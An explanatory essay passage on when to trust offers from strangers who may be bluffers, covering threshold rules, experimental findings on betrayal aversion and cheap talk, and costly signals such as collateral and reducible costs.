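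Akkar proves that giving a buyer more information raises the total gains from trade if it leads her to refuse some offers that she would have accepted. If it leads her to accept offers that she would have refused, the total gains fall, except where she could safely have ignored earlier refusals. They fall because she sees a new reason to accept, but not how many other buyers had reasons to refuse. Akkar concludes that a regulator who wanted the largest total gains would let a buyer accept only if she would still do so knowing that every other buyer had refused. This is stricter than the threshold rule, in which she weighs the number of refusals she expects.

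Earlier refusals matter only if the people who refused knew something about the seller. A buyer who turned down a puppy because her landlord forbids dogs has revealed nothing about him. But an offer that is still open can be more likely to be false than a new one, even if nobody has refused it. A breeder takes the advertisement down when the dog is sold, while a bluffer, who has no dog to sell, can leave his up. If equal numbers of honest and false advertisements appear each week, and the honest ones stay up for one week and the false ones for four, only a fifth of the advertisements up on any day are honest.

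### Harm beyond the payment

A truster may lose more than her payment to a bluffer. A fake puppy seller may have the buyer's address and card details, and a fake roofer may have stripped the tiles before he disappeared. Coleman describes a girl who let a boy she hardly knew walk her home through a wood, where he assaulted her. She had trusted him only to choose the route, and Coleman notes that she could not have known in advance how great the loss might be.

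If a bluffer does extra damage *D* on top of taking the payment *w*, the threshold rises to (*w* + *D*)/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of performance. For a payment of 60 and a value of 100, damage of 20 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.67.

Extra damage can also close a market that would otherwise survive. Take the worked model with *q* = 0.6, and suppose that a single truster sets the payment, with no rivals to bid it up. For each person who could make an offer, she can expect 0.6*w*/80 honest offers, each worth 100 − *w* to her, and 0.4 bluffs, each costing her *w*. Her profit per potential offerer is

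(0.6*w*/80)(100 − *w*) − 0.4*w* = 0.35*w* − 0.0075*w*².

She makes the most, about 4.1, at a payment of 23.3. At that payment, 175 honest parties offer alongside the 400 bluffers, so honest parties make up 30 per cent of the pool, above the threshold of 23 per cent.

If bluffers also do damage *D* each, her profit falls by 0.4*D* per potential offerer at any payment, because every bluffer makes an offer no matter what she pays. Her best payment is still 23.3, and her profit reaches zero when 0.4*D* equals 4.1. She therefore gains from trade only if each bluffer does less than about 10 of extra damage, a tenth of what honest performance is worth.

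Rival trusters face the same limit. They bid the payment up to 46.7 if bluffers do no extra damage, but only to 40 if each bluffer does damage of 5, and to 26.7 if each does 10. When the damage passes 10.2, no payment breaks even and the market closes abruptly, although 175 honest parties were still offering just before. Paying less cannot save the market, because it drives out more honest parties without reducing the damage.

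### Many small deals

A truster can split her money among several offerers. Suppose she has 40 to gain and 60 to lose in total, and splits these stakes equally among independent deals. The table shows her chance of ending with a loss for two shares of good-faith offerers in the pool, one above her threshold of 0.6 and one below it.

| Number of equal deals | Pool share 0.7 (average gain of 10) | Pool share 0.545 (average loss of 5.5) |
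|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 10 | 15% | 51% |
| 100 | 1% | 84% |

Spreading the money makes the actual result more likely to be close to the average, which is the same in every row. This helps a truster whose pool is above the threshold, especially if she could not afford to lose the whole 60 at once. The buyer whose threshold had risen to 0.75 because she risked her rent could return to one near 0.6. For a truster whose pool is below the threshold, spreading turns a gamble she might have won into a nearly certain loss.

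The figures also depend on the deals being independent and on the truster's estimate of the honest share of the pool being right. If one bluffer is behind several of the offers, those deals fail together. An error in her estimate affects every deal. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 50 per cent honest, so her best estimate is 70 per cent. If she makes a hundred small deals at the same time, she has a nearly 50 per cent chance of an overall loss, compared with 1 per cent if the share were known to be 70 per cent. Making the deals one after another would let her stop when too many went bad, which is one reason for a small first stake.

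Spreading a deal across several parties raises the threshold when each bluffer does damage that does not shrink with the size of the deal. If each bluffer does 10 of this damage, the threshold for one large deal is 70/110, or 0.64. With ten deals of a tenth the size, she gains 4 from each honest party and loses 16 to each bluffer, so the threshold is 0.8. A buyer makes this mistake when she gives her card details to ten strangers to risk less money with each.

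### The cost of refusing

Refusing also loses something, since some of the refused offers are honest. At a pool share of 55 per cent, accepting loses an average of 27 to bluffers, and refusing gives up an average of 22 in gains from honest parties. Under the threshold rule, the truster takes the option with the smaller loss, which here is refusing.

The rule includes only the truster's costs. When the puppy buyer refuses an honest breeder, she gives up $400 and he gives up $250. If she counted his gain as well as her own, but not the bluffer's, she would accept whenever *p* exceeded 600/1,250, or 0.48. Between 0.48 and 0.6, refusing is the right choice for her, but it leaves her and the honest breeders worse off in total, on average. She has no reason to take an expected loss for their sake, and if buyers accepted more readily, bluffing would pay better and might attract more bluffers.

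The two costs also differ in how easily people notice them. A cheated truster finds out, while one who refuses an honest offer usually doesn't learn that it was honest. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, cite a 2010 paper that attributes people's undue scepticism about strangers to this asymmetric feedback. Someone who refuses whenever she expects to be cheated gets no evidence that could correct her expectation.

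### What people do in experiments

Compared with the rule, people tend to trust too little when they underestimate how trustworthy strangers are or set their conditions in advance. They tend to trust too much when a particular person is waiting for an answer or when they forget that the other side is acting on private knowledge.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured the threshold that people actually apply. A truster could take a sure $10 or rely on an anonymous partner, who would then either give them both $15 or keep $22 and leave her $8. She could gain $5 or lose $2, so she would break even on average if 2/7 of partners, or about 0.29, were trustworthy. Each truster stated the lowest share of trustworthy partners at which she would take the chance. If the actual share was at least that high, her partner's choice decided her payment. Otherwise she received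 the $10. She therefore gained nothing by misstating her figure.

The 31 trusters asked for 0.54 on average. When a lottery decided between the same payments, 29 others asked for only 0.32, and when the lottery involved no second person, 25 asked for 0.37. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to an aversion to betrayal that goes beyond the money lost. If the value people place on money is roughly proportional to the amount at these small stakes, the gap between 0.54 and 0.32 means that betrayal felt about $3.35 worse than an unlucky draw. Refusing cost these trusters almost nothing, because only 9 of the 31 partners proved trustworthy, which is close to the break-even share.

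A follow-up in six countries, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008), found that the probability of success people required was on average 0.15 higher for trusting a person than for relying on chance. The gap was positive everywhere, from 0.08 in Brazil to 0.25 in Oman, but statistically significant in only four countries. Individuals also differed widely. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* measured both thresholds for each participant and found that 45 per cent demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 23 per cent treated the two alike and 32 per cent demanded better odds from chance. The average gap was only 4 percentage points. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes a brain-imaging study by Aimone and colleagues in which trusters took the risk 63 per cent of the time when a computer decided and 49 per cent when a person did. Male trusters accounted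 for the difference.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the minimum probability people state mixes their dislike of betrayal with their attitudes to unknown odds. When they measured those attitudes separately in an experiment, they found no betrayal aversion. Instead, people responded less to differences in the odds when the odds concerned another person's trustworthiness. They preferred to bet on nature when a good outcome was likely and on the person when it was unlikely. A truster who behaves this way refuses some offers from good pools and accepts some from bad ones.

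In experiments by Dunning and colleagues, people trusted more often than their stated beliefs could justify. A participant could keep $5 or pass it to an anonymous partner, who received $20 and could return $10 or nothing, so passing the money broke even at a 50 per cent chance of return. In two studies, participants put that chance at 45 and 59 per cent on average. Based on their estimates and the odds they required to bet the same money in a lottery, only 30 per cent should have trusted, but 64 per cent did in one study and 56 per cent in the other.

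Participants were also wrong about their partners, 79 per cent of whom returned the money in the first study and 90 per cent in the second. In the first study, passing the money on brought back $7.90 on average, so the 36 per cent who kept their $5 gave up an average of $2.90 each. More people trusted their partners than their own beliefs justified, but the actual return rate would have justified even more people doing so.

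Dunning and colleagues attribute the excess trust to a social norm against implying that a stranger is dishonest. In one test the partner had to decide by flipping a coin, so keeping the $5 implied nothing about the partner's character. The odds of getting the money back were slightly better than before, yet the share who trusted fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Trust did not fall when participants decided in complete privacy, so they were not just trying to impress the experimenter. In an earlier study by the same group, 41 per cent of those who trusted said they did not want to or were ambivalent. The best predictor of the decision was how tense or guilty participants expected to feel if they refused.

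In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) told people the actual odds. When the chance of doubling $5 was 80 per cent, 77.5 per cent of participants bet on a lottery, but only 28.6 per cent did when it was 46 per cent. The same change in the odds had much less effect on their willingness to trust a person. At 46 per cent, where passing on the $5 returned $4.60 on average, significantly more people trusted than gambled. Fetchenhauer and Dunning reconcile their results with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's by arguing that someone who states conditions in advance can avoid betrayal without offending anybody, while someone who must answer a particular person finds it hard to say no.

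These results do not carry over directly to offers from strangers. The experimenters assigned the partners, who had not chosen to make an offer, so the share who honoured trust is closer to a population share than to a pool share. That share also varies with the terms. It was 29 per cent in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment, where a betrayed truster still had $8 of her $10, and 62 per cent in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's, where she had nothing. Reluctance to insult strangers does little harm when 80 per cent of them are honest, but it helps bluffers in a market where the pool share is far below the population share.

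The experiment in *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007), a Caltech working paper, shows how badly people judge a self-selected pool. In it, 86 Princeton students traded an asset whose value depended on two numbers between 0 and 100, one seen by the seller and the other by the buyer. In one version the value was the average of the two. The seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused. The asset was worth the same to both, so one side could gain only what the other lost. A seller should therefore expect buyers to accept only when the price is too low, and a buyer should expect sellers to offer only when it is too high. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that if both sides reason this way, they never trade.

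The students traded between 16 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the version, and sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions. The lines Carrillo and Palfrey fitted to the students' choices show why. A seller with the number 40 typically asked about 58. If buyers had accepted at random, the asset would have been worth 45 on average and she would have gained 13. But buyers typically accepted 58 only when their own number was above about 64, when the asset was worth about 61, so she lost 3. She could have ruled out a loss by asking 70, the most the asset could be worth given her number.

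Carrillo and Palfrey explain part of this behavior with a model in which people overlook the link between what others know and what they do. The sellers priced as though the buyers who accepted were typical of all buyers. A truster makes the same mistake when she judges an offer by the honesty of people in general. The students played twenty rounds, took both roles and saw the other side's number after each round, but Carrillo and Palfrey found no clear improvement between the first ten rounds and the last ten.

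## Why promises alone do not separate the two types

A truster who is unsure whether an offer clears her threshold can ask the offerer whether he means to perform. A good-faith party and a bluffer will both say yes. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and is not bound by them. Cheap talk can still be informative, but only under a condition that trades of trust rarely meet.

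### When cheap talk informs

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the theory of cheap talk in 1982. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites their work and a 1996 paper by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin for the finding that cheap talk can convey information when the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned. Suppose an honest breeder has two puppies at the same price, one calm and one boisterous, and the buyer lives in a small flat. The breeder gains nothing by misleading her about which puppy is calm, so she can believe him.

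In Crawford and Sobel's model, the informed side wants the other to choose somewhat more than is best for her. For example, a roof might need an amount of work that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The roofer knows the amount and would like the homeowner to order 0.1 more. He would inflate any exact figure she took at face value, so she can believe only a rough one. If he says "small job" whenever the right amount is below 0.3, she orders 0.15, the middle of that range. If he says "big job", she orders 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, he would like her to order 0.4, halfway between the two orders, so he has no reason to misreport on either side of 0.3. If he wanted her to order at least 0.25 too much, she could learn nothing from what he said.

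A bluffer and a truster have no such common ground. Let *a* be the chance that the puppy buyer accepts after hearing a particular message. The real breeder expects to gain 250*a* and the bluffer 600*a*, so each picks whichever message makes *a* largest. If "I promise to deliver" worked better than silence, both would say it, and if "I swear on my mother's grave" worked better still, both would say that instead. So no message in use can bring a better response than another. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. If 55 per cent of offers are honest, a buyer who hears a promise should still put the chance that the offer is honest at 55 per cent.

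*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the same result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender prefers a more cooperative response. The receiver's behavior cannot depend on what the sender says, although even a tiny cost of sending messages would make them somewhat informative if that cost differed between types.

### Speakers who dislike lying

Most people mind lying to some degree, but the argument assumes that nobody does. In a common experiment, people report something that only they have seen, such as the roll of a die, and earn more for some reports than for others. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled ninety papers of this kind, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries. According to the summary of this result in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by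 lying.

If a person dislikes lying, their promise is not quite cheap talk. According to *Truth and Deception* (2026), Navin Kartik and colleagues first added lying costs to Crawford and Sobel's model in 2007, and these costs can increase communication enough that both sides prefer to have them.

In the puppy sale, a seller who has a dog delivers it if breaking his promise would feel worse than losing $350. A seller with no dog can only lie and gain $600 or stay away and gain nothing, so he stays away only if lying would feel worse than giving up $600. The same promise therefore does more to make a seller with a dog deliver than to deter a seller without one.

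Aversion to lying should also be weaker among people who make offers than among participants in the die-roll experiments, because those who mind lying most are the least likely to place a false advertisement.

Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, ask whether honest speakers can keep Akerlof's market for used cars from failing. Suppose a good car is worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to its owner, while a bad car is worth 20 to a buyer and 16 to its owner. Of 1,000 cars, 700 are good. If all the owners are willing to lie, they all call their cars good, so buyers will pay no more than the average value of 76. Owners of good cars refuse that price, and only bad cars trade, at 20.

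Now suppose half of the owners are too honest to lie for any price they could hope to get. The 150 honest owners of bad cars admit that their cars are bad and sell them at 20. The label "good" now covers 700 good cars and 150 bad ones. These are worth 85.9 on average, a price that owners of good cars accept. The honest owners of bad cars have helped the honest owners of good ones by raising this average.

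But a dishonest dealer can buy an honestly described bad car for 20 and resell it as good for nearly 86. Once 84 such cars have been resold as good, the average value of cars described that way falls below 80 and the owners of good cars withdraw. Streb and Torrens conclude that honest sellers are not enough to restore trade unless buyers can recognize which goods somebody has already sold as bad, a traceability condition. An ownership record can meet this condition, because an original owner who calls his car good may be telling the truth, whereas a middleman who has just bought it cheaply is lying.

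A stranger's promise doesn't show good faith by itself, because a bluffer can make the same promise. When an honest person with no puppy doesn't advertise one, a bluffer can still post an extra advertisement copied word for word from a real breeder's. The buyer benefits from the breeder's honesty only if she can trace the advertisement to the person who has the dog.

Scruples may also have no effect if they are weak relative to what lying would earn. In the car example, when nobody minds lying, good cars can trade only if they make up at least 75 per cent of the total. Streb and Torrens's result implies that this threshold stays the same if owners' lying costs are spread evenly from zero to a maximum of 60 or less. Sixty is the gap between what a good car is worth to its owner and the price of a known bad one.

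Streb and Torrens also point out that a seller can believably say "this is a bad car", because no one gains by saying it falsely. Likewise, a truster can usually believe an offerer who admits to a limitation, but she has to doubt one who claims to be acting in good faith.

### When the honest answer also pays

Charness and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Participation*, tested both kinds of statement on 510 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They paired each employer with a worker who knew his own talent, which the employer did not. A third of the workers had high talent. If the employer declined to hire, each received $5. A hired worker could choose a simple task, which paid both sides $7, or a difficult one, which paid him $10. A high-talent worker had a five-in-six chance of succeeding at the difficult task, and success earned the employer $12. A low-talent worker always failed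 at it, and the employer got nothing, so a low-talent worker who chose it was in effect a bluffer. In half of the sessions, workers could first send the employer a note in their own words.

Charness and Dufwenberg also ran two versions in which the simple task paid a low-talent worker no more than he would get if he were not hired, so behaving honestly meant giving up any gain. The table gives the share of hired low-talent workers who chose the simple task.

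| Pay if not hired | Pay for the simple task | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $7 | 40% | 78% |
| $5 | $5 | 15% | 19% |
| $7 | $7 | 23% | 18% |

Notes nearly doubled honest behavior in the version where low-talent workers could gain by being honest, and had no detectable effect elsewhere. In that first version, 14 of the 28 low-talent workers wrote that they had low talent and would take the simple task. Employers hired 13 of them, and all 13 took it as promised. Six others claimed high talent. Employers hired all six, and five took the difficult task.

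The samples are small, with between 11 and 23 workers behind each percentage in the table. Aversion to lying also cannot explain the results alone. A low-talent worker gained $3 by taking the difficult task instead of the simple one, whether the simple task paid $7 and no job paid $5, or both paid $7. If people were only weighing that $3 against the discomfort of a lie, notes should have helped equally in both versions.

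Many bluffers are like the workers for whom notes made no difference. A man who advertises a dog he doesn't have has no smaller, honest deal to offer, so he gains nothing by telling the truth. A roofer who can patch a roof but not replace one may have a better option. If the homeowner will pay only for a replacement, he can lie or walk away. If she will also pay for a patch, he can earn something by admitting what he can do, and in the experiment people in his position usually admitted it.

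Workers who lied also tended to choose a lie that was hard to detect. Across all three versions, 14 low-talent workers claimed high talent and then took the difficult task, while only two admitted low talent, promised the simple task and broke the promise. An employer who got nothing from one of the 14 could not tell that worker from an honest high-talent worker who had been unlucky. A bluffer likewise has reason to prefer a promise whose failure could look like bad luck, such as a promise to send a parcel, which might get lost in the post.

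Claims of high talent were still informative. Across all three versions, 26 of the 41 high-talent workers (63 per cent) made such a claim, compared with 20 of the 89 low-talent workers (22 per cent). Most of the others admitted low talent or wrote nothing. In the version that paid $5 for both the simple task and no job, 11 of the 17 claims were true. Employers needed only half of them to be true to gain by hiring, but they hired just 9 of the 17 workers. In the version that paid $7 for both, 6 of the 14 claims (43 per cent) were true, below the 70 per cent employers needed.

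### Messages against observed conduct

The messages in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment were handwritten and free-form. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, used much simpler ones, usually just "split" or "keep". An investor could keep 2 points or hand them to a partner, who then had 8 points to split equally or keep. She stood to gain or lose 2, so her threshold was 0.5. The 240 participants, mostly students in London and Exeter, played five rounds and then ten more, with a new partner each time. Before deciding in the last ten rounds, some investors saw a message from the partner, some saw what the partner had done the last time someone invested with him, and some saw both.

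| What the investor saw | Investors who invested | Partners who then split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Message | 40.5% | 39.9% |
| Last action | 63.3% | 82.5% |
| Both | 71.2% | 87.7% |

Messages had almost no effect. Investors gave some weight to a "split" message in the early rounds, but the effect faded as they gained experience. They invested 82.8 per cent of the time after seeing that the partner had split last time, and 17.9 per cent after seeing that he had kept everything. Partners behaved better partly because they knew that the next investor would be watching, so a record of past conduct influences behaviour as well as informing investors.

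Talk sometimes increases cooperation. In the earlier experiments that Bracht and Feltovich review, people who could talk face to face cooperated substantially more, while those who could send only single letters or numbers through a computer cooperated slightly more, no more, or even less. An unstructured message lets the speaker commit to more, but it also gives a bluffer more to imitate.

Trusters who hear many false claims learn to discount all of them. In *Experience and Gender Effects in an Acquiring-a-Company Experiment Allowing for Value Messages*, Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2015) had 376 students in Jena play thirty rounds of a game in which the owner of a firm told a buyer its value, truthfully or not, and the buyer named a price. Both knew what fraction of the true value the firm was worth to its owner. Owners overstated the value in 71 per cent of messages, told the truth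 in 16 per cent and understated it in 12 per cent.

Buyers grew more suspicious with experience. In the first ten rounds, half of their offers were too low for a truthful owner to gain by accepting, and in the last ten rounds, 65 per cent were. The share of truthful messages did not fall, so truthful owners increasingly received offers that were not worth accepting. Honest parties lose trade here in the same way as in the unravelling market.

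### What liars charge

A seller who lies about quality also has to set a price, and Eriksson and Simpson (2007) found in *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information* that the price can be a weak sign of the lie. They asked 68 people in Sweden and the United States to offer "gadgets" to buyers whose names they saw on a screen. A good gadget was worth 30 Swedish kronor to a buyer and 15 to the seller, and a bad one was worth 15 to a buyer and nothing to the seller. Sellers chose the quality, declared it truthfully or not, and set the price.

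In 332 offers to strangers, the seller claimed that the gadget was good, and 64 per cent of these claims were true. Honest sellers asked 22.89 kronor on average and liars 19.98. Eriksson and Simpson suggest that the liars asked less to make a sale more likely. A liar who cuts his price from 22.89 to 19.98 loses an eighth of his profit, because the gadget is worth nothing to him, while an honest seller who does so loses more than a third.

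The sellers might instead have been easing their consciences by cheating people less. If so, they should have charged friends less for bad gadgets too, but the 52 offers to friends show no such discount. That sample is too small to settle the matter. When all four sellers were strangers, only 31 per cent of buyers took the cheapest offer, and another 31 per cent took the second cheapest. When the cheapest offer came from a friend, 67 per cent took it, although sellers' claims to friends were true only slightly more often, 71 per cent of the time.

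Prices varied so much among both honest sellers and liars that a low price was weak evidence. The gadget sellers also did less harm than real bluffers do, since a cheated buyer still received something worth 15 kronor.

### Quality claims on eBay

In a real market, bold claims can mislead buyers. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, studied baseball cards, whose value depends heavily on their condition. A professional grader will score a card out of 10 and seal it in a plastic case for $6 to $20. Many sellers instead describe the condition themselves, and buyers cannot check the description from a scanned photograph.

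Jin and Kato followed 1,124 eBay auctions over seven months in 2001. Buyers of ungraded cards paid 33 per cent more when the seller claimed a grade of 9, and 51 per cent more when he claimed a 10, than when he claimed a lower grade, after allowing for other features of the auction. Jin and Kato then bought ungraded cards themselves, about half from sellers who made the highest claims and half from sellers who made modest claims or none, and had them graded.

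The genuine cards from the two groups had nearly the same average grade, 7.30 for the high claims and 7.37 for the others. Of the 11 purchases that ended with a counterfeit or no card, 9 came from the high-claim group. Each group had roughly 50 purchases, so about one in six high-claim purchases ended this way, compared with one in twenty-five of the others.

In May 2001 a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a certified grade of 10 sold for about $1,450, while an ungraded copy whose seller claimed a 10 sold for about $94. Anyone who really owned a 10 and knew it would have paid for grading, so the people who claimed a 10 without a certificate were mostly mistaken or lying. Card dealers in shops would say only "7 or 8" when Jin and Kato pressed them for a grade.

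Cheap-talk theory predicts that buyers will ignore sellers' unverified claims, but some buyers in Jin and Kato's study paid extra for them. Jin and Kato think inexperienced buyers most likely misjudged what the claims meant. Because these buyers overpay, empty claims are profitable, and sellers keep making them even though experienced buyers discount them.

### Promises with thousands at stake

On the television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. In *Split or Steal*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) report an average stake of more than $20,000. The contestants talk before choosing, and almost anyone who plans to steal has reason to sound as though he will split.

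*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) classifies contestants' statements of intention by whether they are explicit or implicit, and by whether they are conditional. "I will split" is explicit and unconditional. "I'm not the sort of person who steals" is implicit, and "I'll split if you will" is conditional. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split.

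Turmunkh and colleagues explain this by saying that contestants who steal dislike lying, so they prefer words they can later interpret as true. The low-talent workers in Santa Barbara similarly chose a lie that bad luck could hide. A truster can use this by asking for a plain yes to a question such as whether the seller has the puppy at home today, and noticing if the answer is evasive. Once bluffers know she is listening for evasion, those with no scruples about lying will say yes too, and she will catch only the rest.

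### How far words move the odds

The correction for who makes offers also applies to statements. A statement multiplies the odds that an offerer is honest by the ratio of how often honest parties make it to how often bluffers do. For the claim of high talent in Santa Barbara, the ratio was 63 to 22, or about 2.8. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, the odds that a partner would split were about five times as high if he had split the last time as if he had kept everything. Adding messages did not raise the share who split. On eBay, the odds of receiving a genuine card from a seller who claimed top quality were about a fifth of the odds from a seller who made modest claims, though that figure rests on only 11 frauds.

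The truster in the earlier example has a threshold of 0.6 and faces a pool that is 55 per cent honest. Her odds are about 1.2 to 1 and she needs 1.5 to 1, so a statement has to be about 1.25 times as common among honest parties as among bluffers. If every honest party will make it, about one bluffer in five must refuse to. The ratio of 2.8 would raise her estimate to about 77 per cent, but it comes from people whom a random draw had just put in a position to lie. A seller of imaginary puppies has chosen that position and may have told the same lie to dozens of buyers. If no such seller refuses, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 55 per cent.

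## Signals that bluffers cannot afford

A bluffer will make any promise if he loses nothing by it, but he may avoid an act if he would lose more by it than he could gain from being believed. If the act is still worthwhile for honest parties, a truster who sees it learns something she could not learn from promises. Economists call such an act a signal.

### Spence's condition

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gave the idea its standard form. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and education adds nothing to what they produce. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money.

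Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises any worker's pay by 1. That much education costs a more productive worker 0.75, so he gets it, but it would cost a less productive worker 1.5, so he does not. The employers guessed correctly that the workers with more education are more productive, so they have no reason to change what they pay. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works in the same way.

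A signal therefore separates honest parties from bluffers if it costs an honest party less than he gains by being believed, and costs a bluffer more than he gains. In Spence's example, both kinds of worker gain the same amount, so the signal only has to cost the more productive workers somewhat less. It must also be available in a suitable amount. If workers could buy only one unit or three, one would be too few to deter the less productive, and three would cost the more productive more than they gained.

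### Why a bluffer can outbid an honest party

Being believed is worth more to a bluffer than to an honest party, because the bluffer takes the payment without performing. At a payment of 60, an honest party whose performance costs 50 gains 10, while a bluffer gains 60. If a signal costs them both the same, the bluffer will pay for it whenever the honest party will. To separate them, the signal must cost the honest party less than 10 and the bluffer more than 60, which is more than six times as much. In Spence's model, any difference in cost was enough.

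An honest party who can perform at low cost can spend nearly as much on a signal as it takes to deter a bluffer. If performing costs him 10, he gains 50 from a payment of 60, while a bluffer gains the full 60. Honest parties with high costs are the first to leave an unravelling market and the least able to signal their way back in. Competition among trusters helps them a little. Once a signal has proved somebody honest, trusters will bid up to 100 for his performance. A party with a cost of 50 then gains 50 instead of 10, but the signal has to cost a bluffer more than 100.

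Blumberg (2019), in *Payment Between Friends*, finds a similar problem with signals of generosity. In the model, two friends care to some extent about each other, and one of them sets the price they will charge each other for future favours before either knows who will need help. Blumberg proves that no equilibrium exists in which only the more altruistic type of friend sets a price of zero. A free favour is worth asking for even when it burdens the helper more than it benefits the person asking, so a price of zero can leave the other friend worse off. The selfish type minds this less and therefore gains more from a reputation for altruism. In one of Blumberg's examples, the selfish type chooses a price of zero and the altruistic type chooses a positive one.

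Gifts have the same problem. *Cooperating to show that you care* models a person who can make a sacrifice to help somebody before asking for their trust. In the honest equilibrium, only people who will repay the trust offer the help. But a gift has to cost more than 60 to deter a bluffer who stands to gain 60, so giving it amounts to handing back the payment. An honest party who also spends 50 on performing is working for nothing, which he would do only if he cared enough about the truster. That may be true of a friend but is unlikely of a stranger selling puppies.

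Repeat business can make being trusted worth more to an honest party than to a bluffer. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, by Przepiorka and Diekmann, models two types who face the same temptation in any one deal, but the honest type expects more deals if he keeps his word. In their experiment, an offerer received 5 if the truster refused, 10 for each deal he honoured and 20 for a deal in which he cheated. One type could make only one deal, and the other could expect three on average as long as the truster kept trusting him. Being trusted rather than refused was worth 15 to the first type and 25 to the second, so a signal that cost both types 20 could separate them. If an honest party gains 10 from each trade and a bluffer gains 60 from one, the honest party must expect more than six trades for being trusted to be worth more to him than to the bluffer.

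### Costs that depend on keeping the promise

A single sale offers no future trades, so the signal itself has to cost honest parties and bluffers different amounts. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The paper is about threats between states, but its classification also fits promises. The table applies it to a signal that costs *c*, for the honest party who gains 10 and the bluffer who gains 60.

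| Quek's term | When the sender pays | Example | Honest party's net gain | Bluffer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever he does later | An expensive advertisement | 10 − *c* | 60 − *c* |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever he does | Rent on a shop | 10 − *c* | 60 − *c* |
| Reducible cost | Now, but he recovers it by performing | Materials cut for the job | 10 | 60 − *c* |
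| Tied hands | Later, and only if he breaks his word | A penalty for not delivering | 10 | 60 − *c* |

Sunk and installment costs cannot separate honest parties from bluffers, because a rising cost wipes out the honest party's profit long before the bluffer's. Installment costs may even favour the bluffer. If rent stops when the tenant leaves, a trader who disappears after a month pays much less than one who stays for years. Quek recognizes that a sender may not be committed to paying all the installments, and that such a sender needs some further way to make them believable.

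Reducible and tied-hands costs do not reduce the honest party's gain, and they deter the bluffer once *c* exceeds 60. Collateral is the best-known example. A tied-hands cost works only if someone can collect it, so it does not deter a bluffer who has given a false name.

A reducible cost avoids the problem of collection because the sender has already paid it, but an honest sender loses the money if the truster refuses, since he can recover it only by performing. Suppose he spends 60, and gains 10 if she accepts but loses the 60 if she refuses. The signal is then worth sending only if he thinks the probability that she will accept is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. An unknown roofer calling on a suspicious homeowner is unlikely to have such good odds.

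Preparation can also remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose the roofer's entire cost of 50 is for tiles cut to fit one roof, which nobody else would buy, and laying them costs him nothing. Before he buys the tiles, he could gain 50 more by cheating than by performing. Afterwards he gains nothing by cheating, because he has already spent the 50. If he could resell the tiles for 30, he would still gain 30 by cheating. Quek gives the example of packing one's bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel, which makes the threat easier to carry out.

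The most direct way to penalize only the bluffer is to give up the means of cheating. A breeder who lets the buyer collect the puppy and pay at the door loses almost nothing, while a bluffer loses the whole payment. The truster doesn't have to estimate how much the bluffer could gain by cheating. But if the breeder drives two hours to deliver the dog, he becomes the truster, because the buyer may not be at home. Some honest parties also cannot give up the means of cheating, because they need it to carry out the deal. A borrower must have the money, and a roofer without savings needs the advance to buy tiles. And a bluffer who gives up one means of cheating may keep another, such as the buyer's address and card details.

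Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people judge the four kinds of cost. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
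| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

At the low level, only reducible costs raised credibility. At the high level, reducible and tied-hands costs produced nearly equal ratings, as they should, since the country loses 10 by backing down in both cases. The zero-cost ratings are harder to explain, because they differ by as much as 1.34 points even though a cost of zero is the same under all four headings. That difference is larger than the increase from a high cost in three of the four experiments. The wording evidently influenced people as much as the incentives did. Participants also gave credit for a high sunk cost. A truster who does so in a one-off trade rewards an expense that a bluffer can afford more easily than an honest party can.

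### Signs that honest people show anyway

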